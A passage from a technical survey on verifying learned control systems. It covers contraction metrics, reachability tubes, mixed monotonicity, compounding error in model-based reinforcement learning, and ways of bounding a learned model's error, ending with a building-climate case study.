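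The linear map with matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] has a maximum-norm gain of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If we measure the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, so that y₂ = 10x₂, the equation for the first coordinate becomes x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2y₂. The gain falls to 0.7, so the map is a contraction in the maximum norm in these coordinates.

The drawback is that the starting set has a larger radius in the new units. A box with |x₁| and |x₂| up to 1 has radius 10. The table shows the resulting bounds on x₁ for three choices of scale.

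| Scale of x₂ | Gain per step | Bound after 3 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 91 million |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 14.1 | 0.0002 |
| True maximum | | 1.6 | 0.00008 |

A large scale helps only over long horizons. Errors must also be scaled, so at scale 10 an error of 0.01 in x₂ counts as 0.1. The long-run bound on x₁ is then 0.1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33, while the true limit is 0.1.

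Maidens and Arcak found the same trade-off in continuous time. Picking the norm with the lowest growth rate at each step can be a mistake, because the ball in the new norm must first cover the old one. They therefore choose the norm that minimises the volume of the next ball. For weighted Euclidean norms, this problem is convex once the growth rate is fixed, so they can solve it by searching over the growth rate alone.

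In any norm, the gain is at least the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, which is 0.5 here. In continuous time, the logarithmic norm is at least the largest real part of the eigenvalues. Changing the norm can therefore remove growth that appears only because of the original norm, but it cannot make an unstable system contract.

We can also keep several radii instead of one. *Simulation-based reachability analysis for nonlinear systems using componentwise contraction properties* (Arcak and Maidens, 2017) divides the state into components and analyses the contraction of each separately. In the example, this gives r₁′ = 0.5r₁ + 2r₂ and r₂′ = 0.5r₂. Starting from r₁ = r₂ = 1, these radii match the true maximum at every step, and we don't have to choose a scale.

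### Metrics that vary with the state

Some systems need a distance scale that varies with the state. The system ẋ = −x/(1 + x²) moves every state towards zero, but far from zero the speed decreases with distance. The velocity is −0.4 at x = 2 and −0.3 at x = 3, so trajectories starting at these two points initially move apart. In one dimension, a fixed scale cannot prevent this initial separation because it multiplies all distances by the same factor.

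In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed contraction analysis with a metric that varies with the state. A positive definite matrix M(x) assigns the squared length δᵀM(x)δ to a small displacement δ at x. This length shrinks at a rate of at least λ if the matrix

Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them in this metric.

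For the example, the metric M(x) = (1 + x²)²exp(x²) satisfies the condition with λ = 1. It is equivalent to measuring x in the coordinate y = x·exp(x²/2), which follows ẏ = −y exactly. The scale changes by a factor of 900 between x = 0 and x = 3, so converting back to ordinary distance can multiply the bound by that factor. The resulting bound falls below the starting distance only after about 6.8 seconds.

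For larger systems, finding M by hand is difficult, so designers can train a network to output it. Writing M(x) = B(x)ᵀB(x) + aI with a > 0 makes the metric positive definite whatever the network B outputs. Training enforces the contraction condition only at sampled states, so a verifier has to prove it for the whole region:

1. Build one expression for the matrix in the condition. J contains the derivative of the controller, and Ṁ contains the derivative of the metric network multiplied by the plant's velocity.
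2. Bound every entry of this matrix over a box of states.
3. For each row, add the upper bound on the diagonal entry to the largest absolute values of the other entries. The largest of these sums bounds every eigenvalue from above.
4. If the bound is negative, the box is proved. Otherwise, split the box and repeat.

For example, if both diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix are at most −1.5 and the other entries lie between −1 and 1, no eigenvalue exceeds −0.5. Li and colleagues list contraction among the conditions that α,β-CROWN can check by bounding and splitting, and say the verifier accepts expressions containing Jacobians. Shen and Chou cite work that applies network verifiers to neural contraction metrics.

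Unlike the Lyapunov condition, which needed a tolerance near the equilibrium, the contraction condition can hold with a margin everywhere, because its matrix need not vanish at the equilibrium. But the expression contains derivatives of networks and many products, which are harder to enclose tightly than the networks themselves. The metric network also needs a smooth activation, since the derivative of a ReLU network is discontinuous.

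### Tubes around a simulated trajectory

Using a single growth rate for the whole region can greatly overestimate how far trajectories spread. For example, a trajectory of ẋ = x − x³ that starts near x = 0.2 approaches the equilibrium at 1. The Jacobian, 1 − 3x², is positive until x reaches 0.58 and negative afterwards. A very thin tube around this trajectory therefore doubles in width and then narrows, and after five seconds its width is 0.0057 times the starting width. The largest growth rate on [0, 1], which is 1, gives a factor of 148 instead, and the Lipschitz constant on the same interval, which is 2, gives 22,000.

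Maidens and Arcak therefore compute a new growth rate for every time step:

1. Simulate the trajectory from the centre of the starting ball.
2. Take the current ball and enlarge it by the greatest distance any state can travel during the step. This gives a rough region that contains every trajectory until the next time point.
3. Bound the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over this region by a number c.
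4. Multiply the radius by exp(c·Δt), where Δt is the length of the step, and add a bound on the simulation error.

The last step is the error recursion again, with L = exp(c·Δt). Simulation errors stay bounded along a contracting trajectory instead of growing exponentially.

They tested the method on an electronic oscillator with two state variables whose logarithmic norm is positive in part of the state space. The balls grew there, but the local rates confined this growth to that region. Computing 400 sets took 158 seconds with the Euclidean norm. Choosing a new norm at each step gave visibly tighter sets but took 7,979 seconds. On a model of a chain of gene transcription steps, which contracts in a weighted ℓ₁ norm, the sets shrank exponentially. The method handled systems of this kind with up to 200 state variables.

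A large starting set can need many trajectories, because the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover it grows like ε⁻ⁿ for n state variables. A single ball is often enough for a contracting system, since the error from using only one falls to zero over time.

Lagrangian methods use the combined effect of all the steps. Multiplying one growth factor per step is loose for the same reason as multiplying layer norms in a network. Lagrangian methods follow the matrix D(t), which contains the derivatives of the current state with respect to the starting state and obeys

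Ḋ = J(x(t))D, with D(0) = I.

*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2020) uses interval arithmetic to enclose the values of D over a ball of starting states. Multiplying the starting radius by the largest norm of D, called the stretching factor, gives the new radius.

Their tool LRT-NG also changes the ball's shape. The matrix from the previous example turns a disc of radius 1 into a thin ellipse, and the smallest disc around this ellipse has 18 times its area. LRT-NG uses the derivative at the ball's centre to define an ellipsoid that follows the true set's shape, and Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that this ellipsoid has the smallest volume for that derivative. An earlier version minimised the stretching factor instead, which they call "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". Interval errors can still make the ellipsoid extend beyond the Euclidean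 ball, so LRT-NG keeps the intersection of the two.

In a comparison with three other tools, including Flow*, LRT-NG was the only one that could handle the two neural ODEs in the benchmark set. Neural ODEs are differential equations whose velocity is the output of a network.

GoTube (Gruenbacher et al., 2022) gives probabilistic bounds instead of certain ones so that it can handle larger systems. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), it works on black-box models and uses Lipschitz continuity to bound the spread of trajectories statistically. It treats each time point independently, so looseness does not accumulate over the horizon. Shen and Chou point out that its guarantees are statistical rather than formal. The tube contains the trajectories with a stated probability, so it isn't a strict over-approximation.

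### Jacobian bounds and mixed monotonicity

We can also use Jacobian bounds to move the sides of a box directly. A function f is mixed monotone if we can write f(x) = g(x, x), where g(x, x̂) increases with x and decreases with x̂. To find a lower bound on f over a box, we evaluate g with x at the lower corner and x̂ at the upper corner. For example, x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is at its lower end and x₂ is at its upper end.

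In continuous time there is a further saving. A trajectory can leave a box only by crossing one of its sides, so each side only has to keep up with the states on that side. Consider

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ − x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂.

Let the box be [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂]. On the side x₁ = u₁, the outward velocity is greatest at x₂ = l₂, so u̇₁ = −2u₁ − l₂. The other three sides have similar equations. Together, the four equations form a system of ordinary differential equations called the embedding system. A single trajectory of it encloses every trajectory of the original system that starts in the initial box.

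The box starts as [−1, 1] in both coordinates, and its half-width shrinks like exp(−t). This rate matches the logarithmic norm in the maximum norm, −2 + 1 = −1. The true set shrinks faster, like exp(−2t), while rotating, and the box can't represent the rotation.

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) applies mixed monotonicity to neural ODEs, where it requires only bounds on the network's Jacobian, and compares it with CORA's zonotopes and NNV 2.0's star sets. On a spiral with two state variables, mixed monotonicity was about 30 times faster than CORA, but its set was 15 times as large by the paper's measure. On a system with five variables, it was 16 times faster than CORA and gave sets 1.6 to 2.1 times as large. Its sets were smaller than NNV's in all three reported projections.

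They also used the fact that a neural ODE maps the boundary of the starting set to the boundary of the reachable set. Propagating only pieces of the boundary halved the size of the reachable set computed for the spiral and still took less than a sixth of CORA's time.

With a neural controller, the method also has to track how the action depends on the state. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) does this by combining Jacobian bounds on the plant with linear bounds on the controller. For ẋ = 2x + u with u = −3x, it adds the slopes 2 and −3 to get −1 before computing the interval.

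Their toolbox runs on graphics processors, which makes splitting the starting set fast. For a vehicle with four state variables and a neural controller, it computed tubes for 1,296 pieces in 0.20 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

In the 2026 ARCH competition, immrax verified adaptive cruise control in 0.12 seconds with a continuously acting controller, while the other tools, which used a sampled controller, took 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. But Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax was the slowest of the four tools on the navigation task with the set-based controller, needing 225 pieces and 32.6 seconds. There it used a newer method that propagates polytopes instead of boxes.

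### Compounding error in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. The agent predicts several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model, so every prediction after the first starts from a slightly wrong state.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the error recursion for this setting. Suppose the model's prediction is within Δ of the truth after one step from any state, and both start from the same state and follow the same sequence of actions. Then the error after n steps is at most

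Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's. This is the errors' part of the earlier recursion, with Δ for e and K for L.

We can use the smaller constant because there are two ways to split the error of a step. One applies the model to both the predicted and the real state, then compares the model with the real dynamics at the real state. The other applies the real dynamics to both states and makes the comparison at the predicted state. Either way, the comparison adds at most Δ. The bound is tight for linear systems. If the real map is Ks and the model is Ks + Δ, the error equals the bound at every step.

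Their theorem also covers random transitions. It measures the gap between two probability distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the real system randomly adds or subtracts 1 and the model adds or subtracts 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between their predictions from the same state is 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite because the possible outcomes don't overlap.

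Forcing the model's Lipschitz constant below 1 keeps the bound on compounding error finite, but the model then cannot be accurate where the real system stretches distances. Suppose the real system stretches a region of width 2 by a factor of 1.2. Its outputs at the two ends differ by 2.4, while those of a model with constant 0.9 differ by at most 1.8, so the model must be wrong by at least 0.3 at one end. With Δ = 0.3, the long-run error bound is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, which is larger than the region's width.

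Asadi and colleagues saw this trade-off in experiments. They trained models of two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum, while limiting the size of the network's weights. Policies trained inside these models did best on the actual task when the limit was intermediate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the theorem, and contrasts it with older results in which the error grows with the square of the planning horizon.

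Agents that plan with a flawed model may also exploit its errors by choosing actions whose results the model overestimates. The bound still applies because Δ covers every state and action, but a low average error on test data would not be enough to guarantee it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many practical methods respond to compounding error by planning only a few steps ahead or by estimating the model's uncertainty. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead trains a model to predict the state after a whole sequence of actions. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but the longer prediction has its own error.

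### Comparison with set propagation

Contraction bounds work best when the system contracts, the horizon is long and a good metric is known. The tube then narrows over time, whereas the remainders in a Taylor model tend to accumulate. Each step needs only one simulated state and a bound on the Jacobian, so the method is practical for large systems and frequent recomputation.

Lipschitz bounds can be looser than those from set propagation, even on a contracting system, if the constant is overestimated. The previous section's controller, u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), halves the state at each reading through x′ = x + 0.5u, so the exact constant is 0.5. If we instead compute the constant by letting each unstable neuron have any slope between 0 and 1, the controller's slope can be anywhere from −2 to 0 and the closed loop's from 0 to 1. This gives L = 1, so the radius never shrinks, whereas it shrank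 with linear bounds.

Set propagation also works better over short horizons and when the starting set is much wider in some directions than in others. A zonotope or Taylor model records how the coordinates depend on each other, while a ball has only a radius and a fixed shape. A verifier can also use both approaches and intersect the resulting sets.

### Unstable dynamics and contact

In an unstable system, nearby trajectories separate, so every sound method must produce a growing set. Lipschitz bounds overestimate this growth by applying the fastest rate to all directions. Better measurements or models extend the usable horizon only slightly. With L = 1.2, making both the starting radius and the error per step ten times smaller adds fewer than 13 steps. Adding feedback that makes the closed loop contract is more effective, as is measuring the state again and restarting the tube from a small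 ball.

Contact between objects can be even harder to handle because it makes velocities jump. Suppose two balls fall onto a hard floor, one from 1 metre and the other from slightly higher, and bounce without losing speed. Just after the lower ball hits the floor, it moves up at about 4.4 metres per second while the other still moves down at about the same speed. Their velocities differ by about 8.9 metres per second, however close their starting heights were. At that moment, the map from starting height to velocity has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no fixed rescaling of the coordinates can give it one.

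A simulator can replace the hard floor with a stiff spring, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but very large. With a spring stiffness of a million newtons per metre and a 1-kilogram ball, a displacement of 1 millimetre changes the acceleration by 1,000 metres per second squared. Scaling position by 1,000 relative to velocity stops the distance between trajectories from growing during contact, but makes it grow rapidly during free flight. Switching between metrics suited to flight and contact can enlarge the norm ball that bounds the reachable states by a factor of 1,000 at every bounce.

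Set propagation can handle a hard floor by splitting the set at the moment of impact into states that have bounced and states that have not. The motion within each part is smooth. Splitting takes a lot of computation when many contacts can happen in different orders.

A network trained to predict the dynamics is continuous if it uses ordinary activations, so it cannot reproduce the jump from −4.4 to 4.4 metres per second. For some state near the jump, its prediction must be wrong by at least 4.4 metres per second. A recursion that uses a single worst-case error would have to add that amount at every step, even when the ball is far from the floor.

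## Bounding the gap between a learned model and the real system

A reachable set computed from a learned model gives no guarantee about the real system unless we bound the model's error. To use the error recursion from the previous section, we need a number e that bounds this error at every state the system may visit and every action it may take there.

Data alone cannot provide e. Suppose a model predicts x′ = 0.5x and agrees exactly with measurements at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The real system could still jump to 100 from x = 0.05. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot about to carry out a fixed sequence of actions, with only a few measured transitions available. If the actions take the robot into a region without measurements, the data are consistent with systems whose trajectories differ by any amount. No method can contain all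 these trajectories in a bounded set unless it restricts how the model's error behaves away from the data. Most methods add such a restriction, usually a Lipschitz constant. Others contain the trajectory only with a stated probability.

### The sampling bound

Let f be the real map from a state and action to the next state, and let g be the model. We write z for a state and action together. Suppose that on some region:

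- f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g;
- every point lies within a distance δ of a noise-free sample;
- the model's error at the samples is at most m.

For any point z, let s be the nearest sample. Going from f(z) to g(z) by way of the sample gives

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(z) − f(s)‖ + ‖f(s) − g(s)‖ + ‖g(s) − g(z)‖ ≤ L_f δ + m + L_g δ.

The error on the whole region is therefore at most m + (L_f + L_g)δ. With Lipschitz constants of 1.2 and 1.1, an error of m = 0.01 at the samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.125. The (L_f + L_g)δ term contributes 0.115 of this, so fitting the data better would hardly reduce the bound. If the measurements contain noise of up to 0.02, the true error at a sample can be 0.02 larger than the measured one, and the bound rises to 0.145.

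We can replace L_f + L_g with the Lipschitz constant of f − g, which is never larger. If f(x) = 1.2x and g(x) = 1.1x, the difference is 0.1x and its constant is 0.1, so the bound falls from 0.125 to 0.015. A verifier can compute L_g from the network's weights, but both L_f and the constant of f − g depend on the unknown system.

### How many samples it takes

As in DeepGO's search for extreme outputs, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If every coordinate of z ranges from −1 to 1 and we measure distance in the maximum norm, a grid with δ = 0.05 needs 64 million samples for six coordinates and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 12. Halving δ multiplies the number of samples by 64 for six coordinates and by 4,096 for 12. Actions count as coordinates too, so a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four controls has 16.

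Choosing each sample in the light of earlier ones can reduce this number. Finding the model's largest error is a maximisation problem, and Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz determined how many evaluations it takes to certify the maximum of a Lipschitz function h to within ε. In d dimensions, the number is nearly proportional to the integral of

1/(max h − h(z) + ε)ᵈ

over the region. If the error is almost the same everywhere, this is about as many points as a grid needs. If it falls steeply away from a single peak, the integral grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε. To benefit, an experimenter must know a Lipschitz constant and be able to put the system into any chosen state, which may be dangerous or impossible.

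### The constant is unknown

Each pair of noise-free samples gives a slope, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. The largest slope in the data is only a lower bound on L_f, just as the largest sampled gradient of a network is only a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the sampling bound requires an upper bound on L_f.

Suppose the real system follows x′ = 0.5x except for a narrow triangular bump between x = 0 and x = 0.1, which adds 0.2 at its peak. Samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on all lie on the straight line, so the slope between any two of them is 0.5. If the model is 0.5x, using 0.5 as the Lipschitz constant for both the system and the model gives an error bound of 0.05. The true error at the peak is 0.2, and the system's true Lipschitz constant is 4.5.

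Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot be estimated unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a supremum over all inputs. Data can instead provide a lower confidence bound that approaches the true constant as samples accumulate. Noise can push the estimate too high. If two measurements are taken 0.01 apart, each with noise of up to 0.05, the measured slope can be too large by 10.

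Convergence can also be slow. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability that n uniform random samples underestimate the constant by more than a tolerance τ. With d inputs, the bound is

3 exp(−nκτ²ᵈ⁻¹),

where κ depends on d. For six inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, it is useful only once n reaches about 10¹¹/κ. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, derived lower limits on the number of samples that any method needs, with and without noise. They also found an algorithm, based on least-squares regression, that matches the best possible rate for noise-free data and for Gaussian noise.

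### An extreme-value estimate and a trusted domain

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, extrapolate from the slopes in the data to a larger constant. They work with the difference f − g:

1. Draw random pairs of points from the region in batches, and compute the slope of f − g for each pair.
2. Keep the largest slope in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, as CLEVER does with gradient norms, and take its upper limit as the estimate.
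4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the data, and stop if it fails.
5. Add a margin in proportion to the standard error of the estimate. For a confidence of 97.5%, the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

The method estimates three constants, one for the error and two for parts of the model. Each estimate is large enough with probability 97.5%, so all three are large enough with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. In that case, the guarantee covers every plan in the region for unlimited time. However, the 97.5% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Passing the test also shows only that the data do not clearly contradict the distribution, not that the distribution is right. The narrow bump from the earlier example would go undetected if no sample landed on it.

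The bound applies only in a trusted domain, the union of balls of radius r around training points where the model is accurate. A larger r leaves more room for planning but usually increases the error bound ε. Knuth and colleagues increase r until it exceeds ε, and stop without a valid domain if the Lipschitz constant of f − g reaches 1. Any planned state-action pair within r − ε of a training point is then at least ε from the domain's boundary, so the model's error cannot take the real system outside the domain.

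To stop errors from compounding, the method requires at least as many control inputs as state variables. The controller can then choose an action that, according to the model, returns the system to the plan in a single step. The real system misses by at most ε each time, so it stays within ε of the plan however long the plan is. The planner checks in advance that such an action exists and is within the actuators' limits.

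The table gives the results in simulation. Tracking error is the distance between the planned and actual states.

| System | Samples for the model | Samples for the constant | Error bound ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
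| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

No run exceeded its bound. A planner not restricted to the trusted domain had average maximum errors of 8.7 on the test system and 10.6 on the quadrotor. Feedback was also essential. On the test system, plans inside the trusted domain had an average maximum error of 12.8 when the robot executed them without it.

The method relies on extrapolation from sparse samples. The quadrotor has six states and six controls, so its 9 million points are only as many as a 12-dimensional grid would have with fewer than four values per coordinate. For the robot arm without obstacles, 275 points had to represent the steepest part of an error function with 14 inputs. The method also assumes that the real system is deterministic. With random dynamics, two identical inputs can give different outputs, which makes the slope infinite.

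### Joining the error bound to a contraction metric

Most vehicles have fewer controls than states, so they cannot return to a plan in one step. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) replace the one-step correction with a controller that makes the learned model contract towards the plan. They train networks for the dynamics, the contraction metric and, where necessary, the controller.

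Their error bound varies with position. If L is the constant of f − g and eᵢ is the model's error at sample zᵢ, the error at z is at most

min over i of (L‖z − zᵢ‖ + eᵢ).

This is small near accurate samples and grows with distance from them, so the planner can favour regions where the tube stays narrow.

The complication is that the real system may be some distance from the plan, where the error can be larger. Suppose the model contracts at a rate of 0.5, the error on the plan is at most 0.01, and L is 0.1. The radius r of the tube then obeys

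ṙ ≤ −0.5r + 0.01 + 0.1r = −0.4r + 0.01.

The radius approaches 0.025, compared with 0.02 for a constant error. If L were 0.5 or more, the contraction would no longer keep the radius bounded.

In the general formula, L is multiplied by a factor that measures how unevenly the metric stretches different directions. For a simulated rope with 22 state variables, this reduces the contraction rate from 0.0625 to about 0.02. For a quadrotor, the bound must also allow for feedback, which moves the actions away from the planned ones. With the published constants, the rate then falls from 0.09 to about −0.06, so the guaranteed tube can widen over time even though the learned model contracts.

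Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four simpler ones. The table shows how many runs left their computed tubes.

| Error bound and planning region | Car, 50 runs | Quadrotor, 65 runs | Rope, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-dependent, trusted domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, trusted domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, trusted domain | 0 (no plan in 19) | no plan found | 6 |
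| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Position-dependent, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

Using the largest error at any training point as a single bound ruled out every quadrotor plan. For the rope, that bound was too small, because the model's error was larger between training points than at any of them. The position-dependent bound also failed outside the trusted domain, where the estimated Lipschitz constant no longer applied.

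All runs on the same system used the same estimated constants, so 125 runs without a violation are weaker evidence than 125 independent tests would be. The guarantee depends on five such estimates, including one to confirm that the metric is valid throughout the domain. If each estimate holds with probability 97.5%, all five hold with probability about 88%.

### Set membership and matrix zonotopes

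Set-membership methods keep every system that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, describes the version called Lipschitz interpolation. If f has constant L and the noise is at most ē, a measurement y at a point s implies

y − ē − L‖x − s‖ ≤ f(x) ≤ y + ē + L‖x − s‖.

The method takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound over all measurements. Suppose L = 1, ē = 0.05, and the measurements are 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. Then f(0.5) lies between −0.05 and 0.55, and the prediction is the midpoint, 0.25. Mario Milanese and Carlo Novara proved in 2004 that no tighter bounds follow from the same information, and that the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error.

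These bounds hold at every x if L and ē are correct. Data can show that L or ē is wrong but can't prove that both are right. For example, if the second measurement were 1.5, L would have to be at least 1.4. ForeReach, the method in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, applies the same idea to the model's error instead of the whole system. The user must supply a Lipschitz bound for each component of the error. ForeReach then propagates a zonotope along the planned actions and certifies the plan only if the resulting tube stays in the domain where the bounds apply and avoids the unsafe set.

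For a linear system with bounded noise, Amr Alanwar and colleagues compute a matrix zonotope, a set of matrices formed by adding bounded multiples of fixed matrices to a centre matrix, that contains every system matrix consistent with the data. For example, if x′ = ax + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and x = 1 led to 0.55 and x = 2 led to 1.05, then the values of a consistent with the data are exactly those in [0.475, 0.575]. The matrix zonotope calculation uses a least-squares inverse of the data and gives the slightly larger range [0.47, 0.59]. With this range and the noise bound, states between 1 and 1.2 lead to next states between 0.37 and 0.81.

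Linear systems require no Lipschitz constant or dense grid because linearity determines what happens between samples. The data only have to vary enough for the inverse to exist. For nonlinear systems, Alanwar and colleagues fit a linear model, bound its error at the samples, and add a Lipschitz term for the space between them. This again requires dense samples and a Lipschitz constant, which is unknown.

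### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that grows with distance from the data. Its kernel, a function of two points, determines how strongly a measurement at one point informs the prediction at another. Each kernel also defines a norm that measures how rough a function is. If f has norm at most B and the data are noise-free, then

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x) at every x.

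With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, σ ≈ 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 from a single sample. If B is 2, the error there is at most Bσ ≈ 0.2. With noisy data, the bound needs a larger factor than B, and it then holds at all states simultaneously with a chosen probability.

B has the same role as a Lipschitz constant, and finite data cannot provide an upper bound on it either. The kernel must also suit the system. For example, a very smooth kernel is a poor choice for a robot that makes contact with objects.

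Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used these confidence bounds in 2017 to find states from which a controller safely reaches an equilibrium, and to enlarge that region as new data arrived. In 2018, Torsten Koller and colleagues used them to enclose a system's future states in ellipsoids over a fixed horizon. Knuth and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes can handle random dynamics, but their uncertainty grows without limit over long horizons unless a feedback controller is already available. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) applies Gaussian processes to a compressed state to handle systems with many variables.

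### Conformal prediction and scenario methods

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error using calibration data held out from training, and it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. If we take the 95th smallest of 99 calibration errors as the bound, the error at a new point will be within it with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new point comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

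*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) trains a second model to predict how the dynamics model's error varies with the state and action. It uses calibration data to turn these predictions into high-probability error bounds, which a controller uses to plan. Shen and Chou suggest adding such bounds to their own reachable sets.

A plan with 20 steps needs all 20 bounds to hold. One way to guarantee 95% overall is to require 99.75% at each step, which takes at least 399 calibration points. Another is to calibrate on whole trajectories, using the largest error in each.

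Scenario optimisation also works from random samples. *From Global to Local* (2026) uses it to estimate how far trajectories can separate under a learned controller, replacing a Lipschitz constant that gave overly cautious results. In the simplest case, we take the largest value among independent samples. With 1,375 samples, we can be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of new samples would exceed that value. The same number is enough in two dimensions or 200 because the guarantee, unlike the sampling bound, allows exceptions.

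### "For all states" and "with high probability"

Suppose states range from −1 to 1 and a model is exact except on an interval of width 0.002, where its error is 1. This interval contains 0.1% of uniformly distributed states. A sample of 1,000 such states has a 37% chance of missing it, and a conformal bound close to zero would then be correct for 99.9% of new uniform states. But if the interval surrounds the equilibrium, a good controller brings the system into it and keeps it there, so almost every prediction made while the controller runs is wrong.

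A planner that exploits the model's errors can have the same effect, because the states it visits no longer follow the calibration distribution, even though the real system hasn't changed.

The word "probability" also refers to different things in different methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Where the bound holds | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz interpolation | correct L and noise bound | every state in the region | nothing |
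| Matrix zonotopes, linear case | linearity and a noise bound | every state | nothing |
| Gaussian process | suitable kernel and correct B | every state in the region | measurement noise |
| Extreme-value estimate | maxima follow the fitted distribution | every state in the trusted domain | samples used for the estimate |
| Conformal prediction | new data follow the calibration distribution | a new random state | calibration data and the new state |

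With a 97.5% extreme-value guarantee, there is a 2.5% chance that the constant is too small, and the guarantee may then fail repeatedly. A 97.5% conformal guarantee allows individual predictions to fail even when the method works as intended.

### Case study: heating and cooling eight houses

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) combines a certified constant for a network with estimated constants for the system it controls. The network sets heating and cooling targets every 10 minutes for eight experimental houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco, simulated in EnergyPlus. The goal is to prove that once all eight temperatures are between 20 and 26 °C, they stay there.

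The argument resembles the one for the sampling bound, but uses recorded transitions in place of a learned model. For any state, there should be a similar recorded state whose next temperatures are known. Lipschitz constants then limit how far the original state's next temperatures can differ from the recorded ones. This limit, r, has four parts.

| Source of the difference | Lipschitz constant | Distance to the data | Contribution |
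|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 34.6 | 0.0107 | 0.372 °C |
| Other 76 state variables | 310.0 | 0.00089 | 0.277 °C |
| Control targets | 13.5 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances | 160.3 | 0.0001 | 0.016 °C |

The total is 0.997 °C. Ziadi and colleagues subtract it from 3 °C, half the width of the comfort band, and report a safety margin of 2.003 °C.

The only certified constant is 8.298, a Lipschitz bound on the policy network that holds for all inputs. It comes from LipSDP, which gave a bound 58% lower than the product of the layer norms. The other constants are the largest slopes found in simulated data, so they are lower bounds on the true values, apart from distortions caused by other variables changing at the same time. Each of the four contributions contains one of these estimates, so the entire safety guarantee is conditional on them.

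The guarantee also depends on the data covering all relevant states. Ziadi and colleagues measure coverage by the largest distance from any data point to its nearest neighbour, but this distance can be small even when the data leave large gaps. For example, the points 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01 are all within 0.01 of a neighbour, but 0.5 is 0.49 away from the nearest point. Covering the eight temperatures alone to within 0.0107 °C would take at least 4 × 10¹⁹ points, whereas a simulated year has only 52,560 time steps.

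The theorem requires every recorded next temperature to be at least r inside the limits, which means between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. Ziadi and colleagues report that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, so the published evidence also doesn't show that this requirement is met. The margin of 2.003 °C doesn't show this either, because it is calculated from r and the width of the band, not from the recorded temperatures.

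Ziadi and colleagues trained a separate version of their policy for the certificate, giving comfort 99% of the weight in its reward. The study's main comfort result came from a different version, which left the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for a rule-based controller.

They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the estimated constants and on the operating conditions in the data. Since those data come from EnergyPlus, the certificate would prove safety only for the simulated houses, even if the constants were correct and the data covered all operating conditions. Extending the proof to real houses would require a bound on the simulator's error.

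## Numerical error and software faults in verifiers

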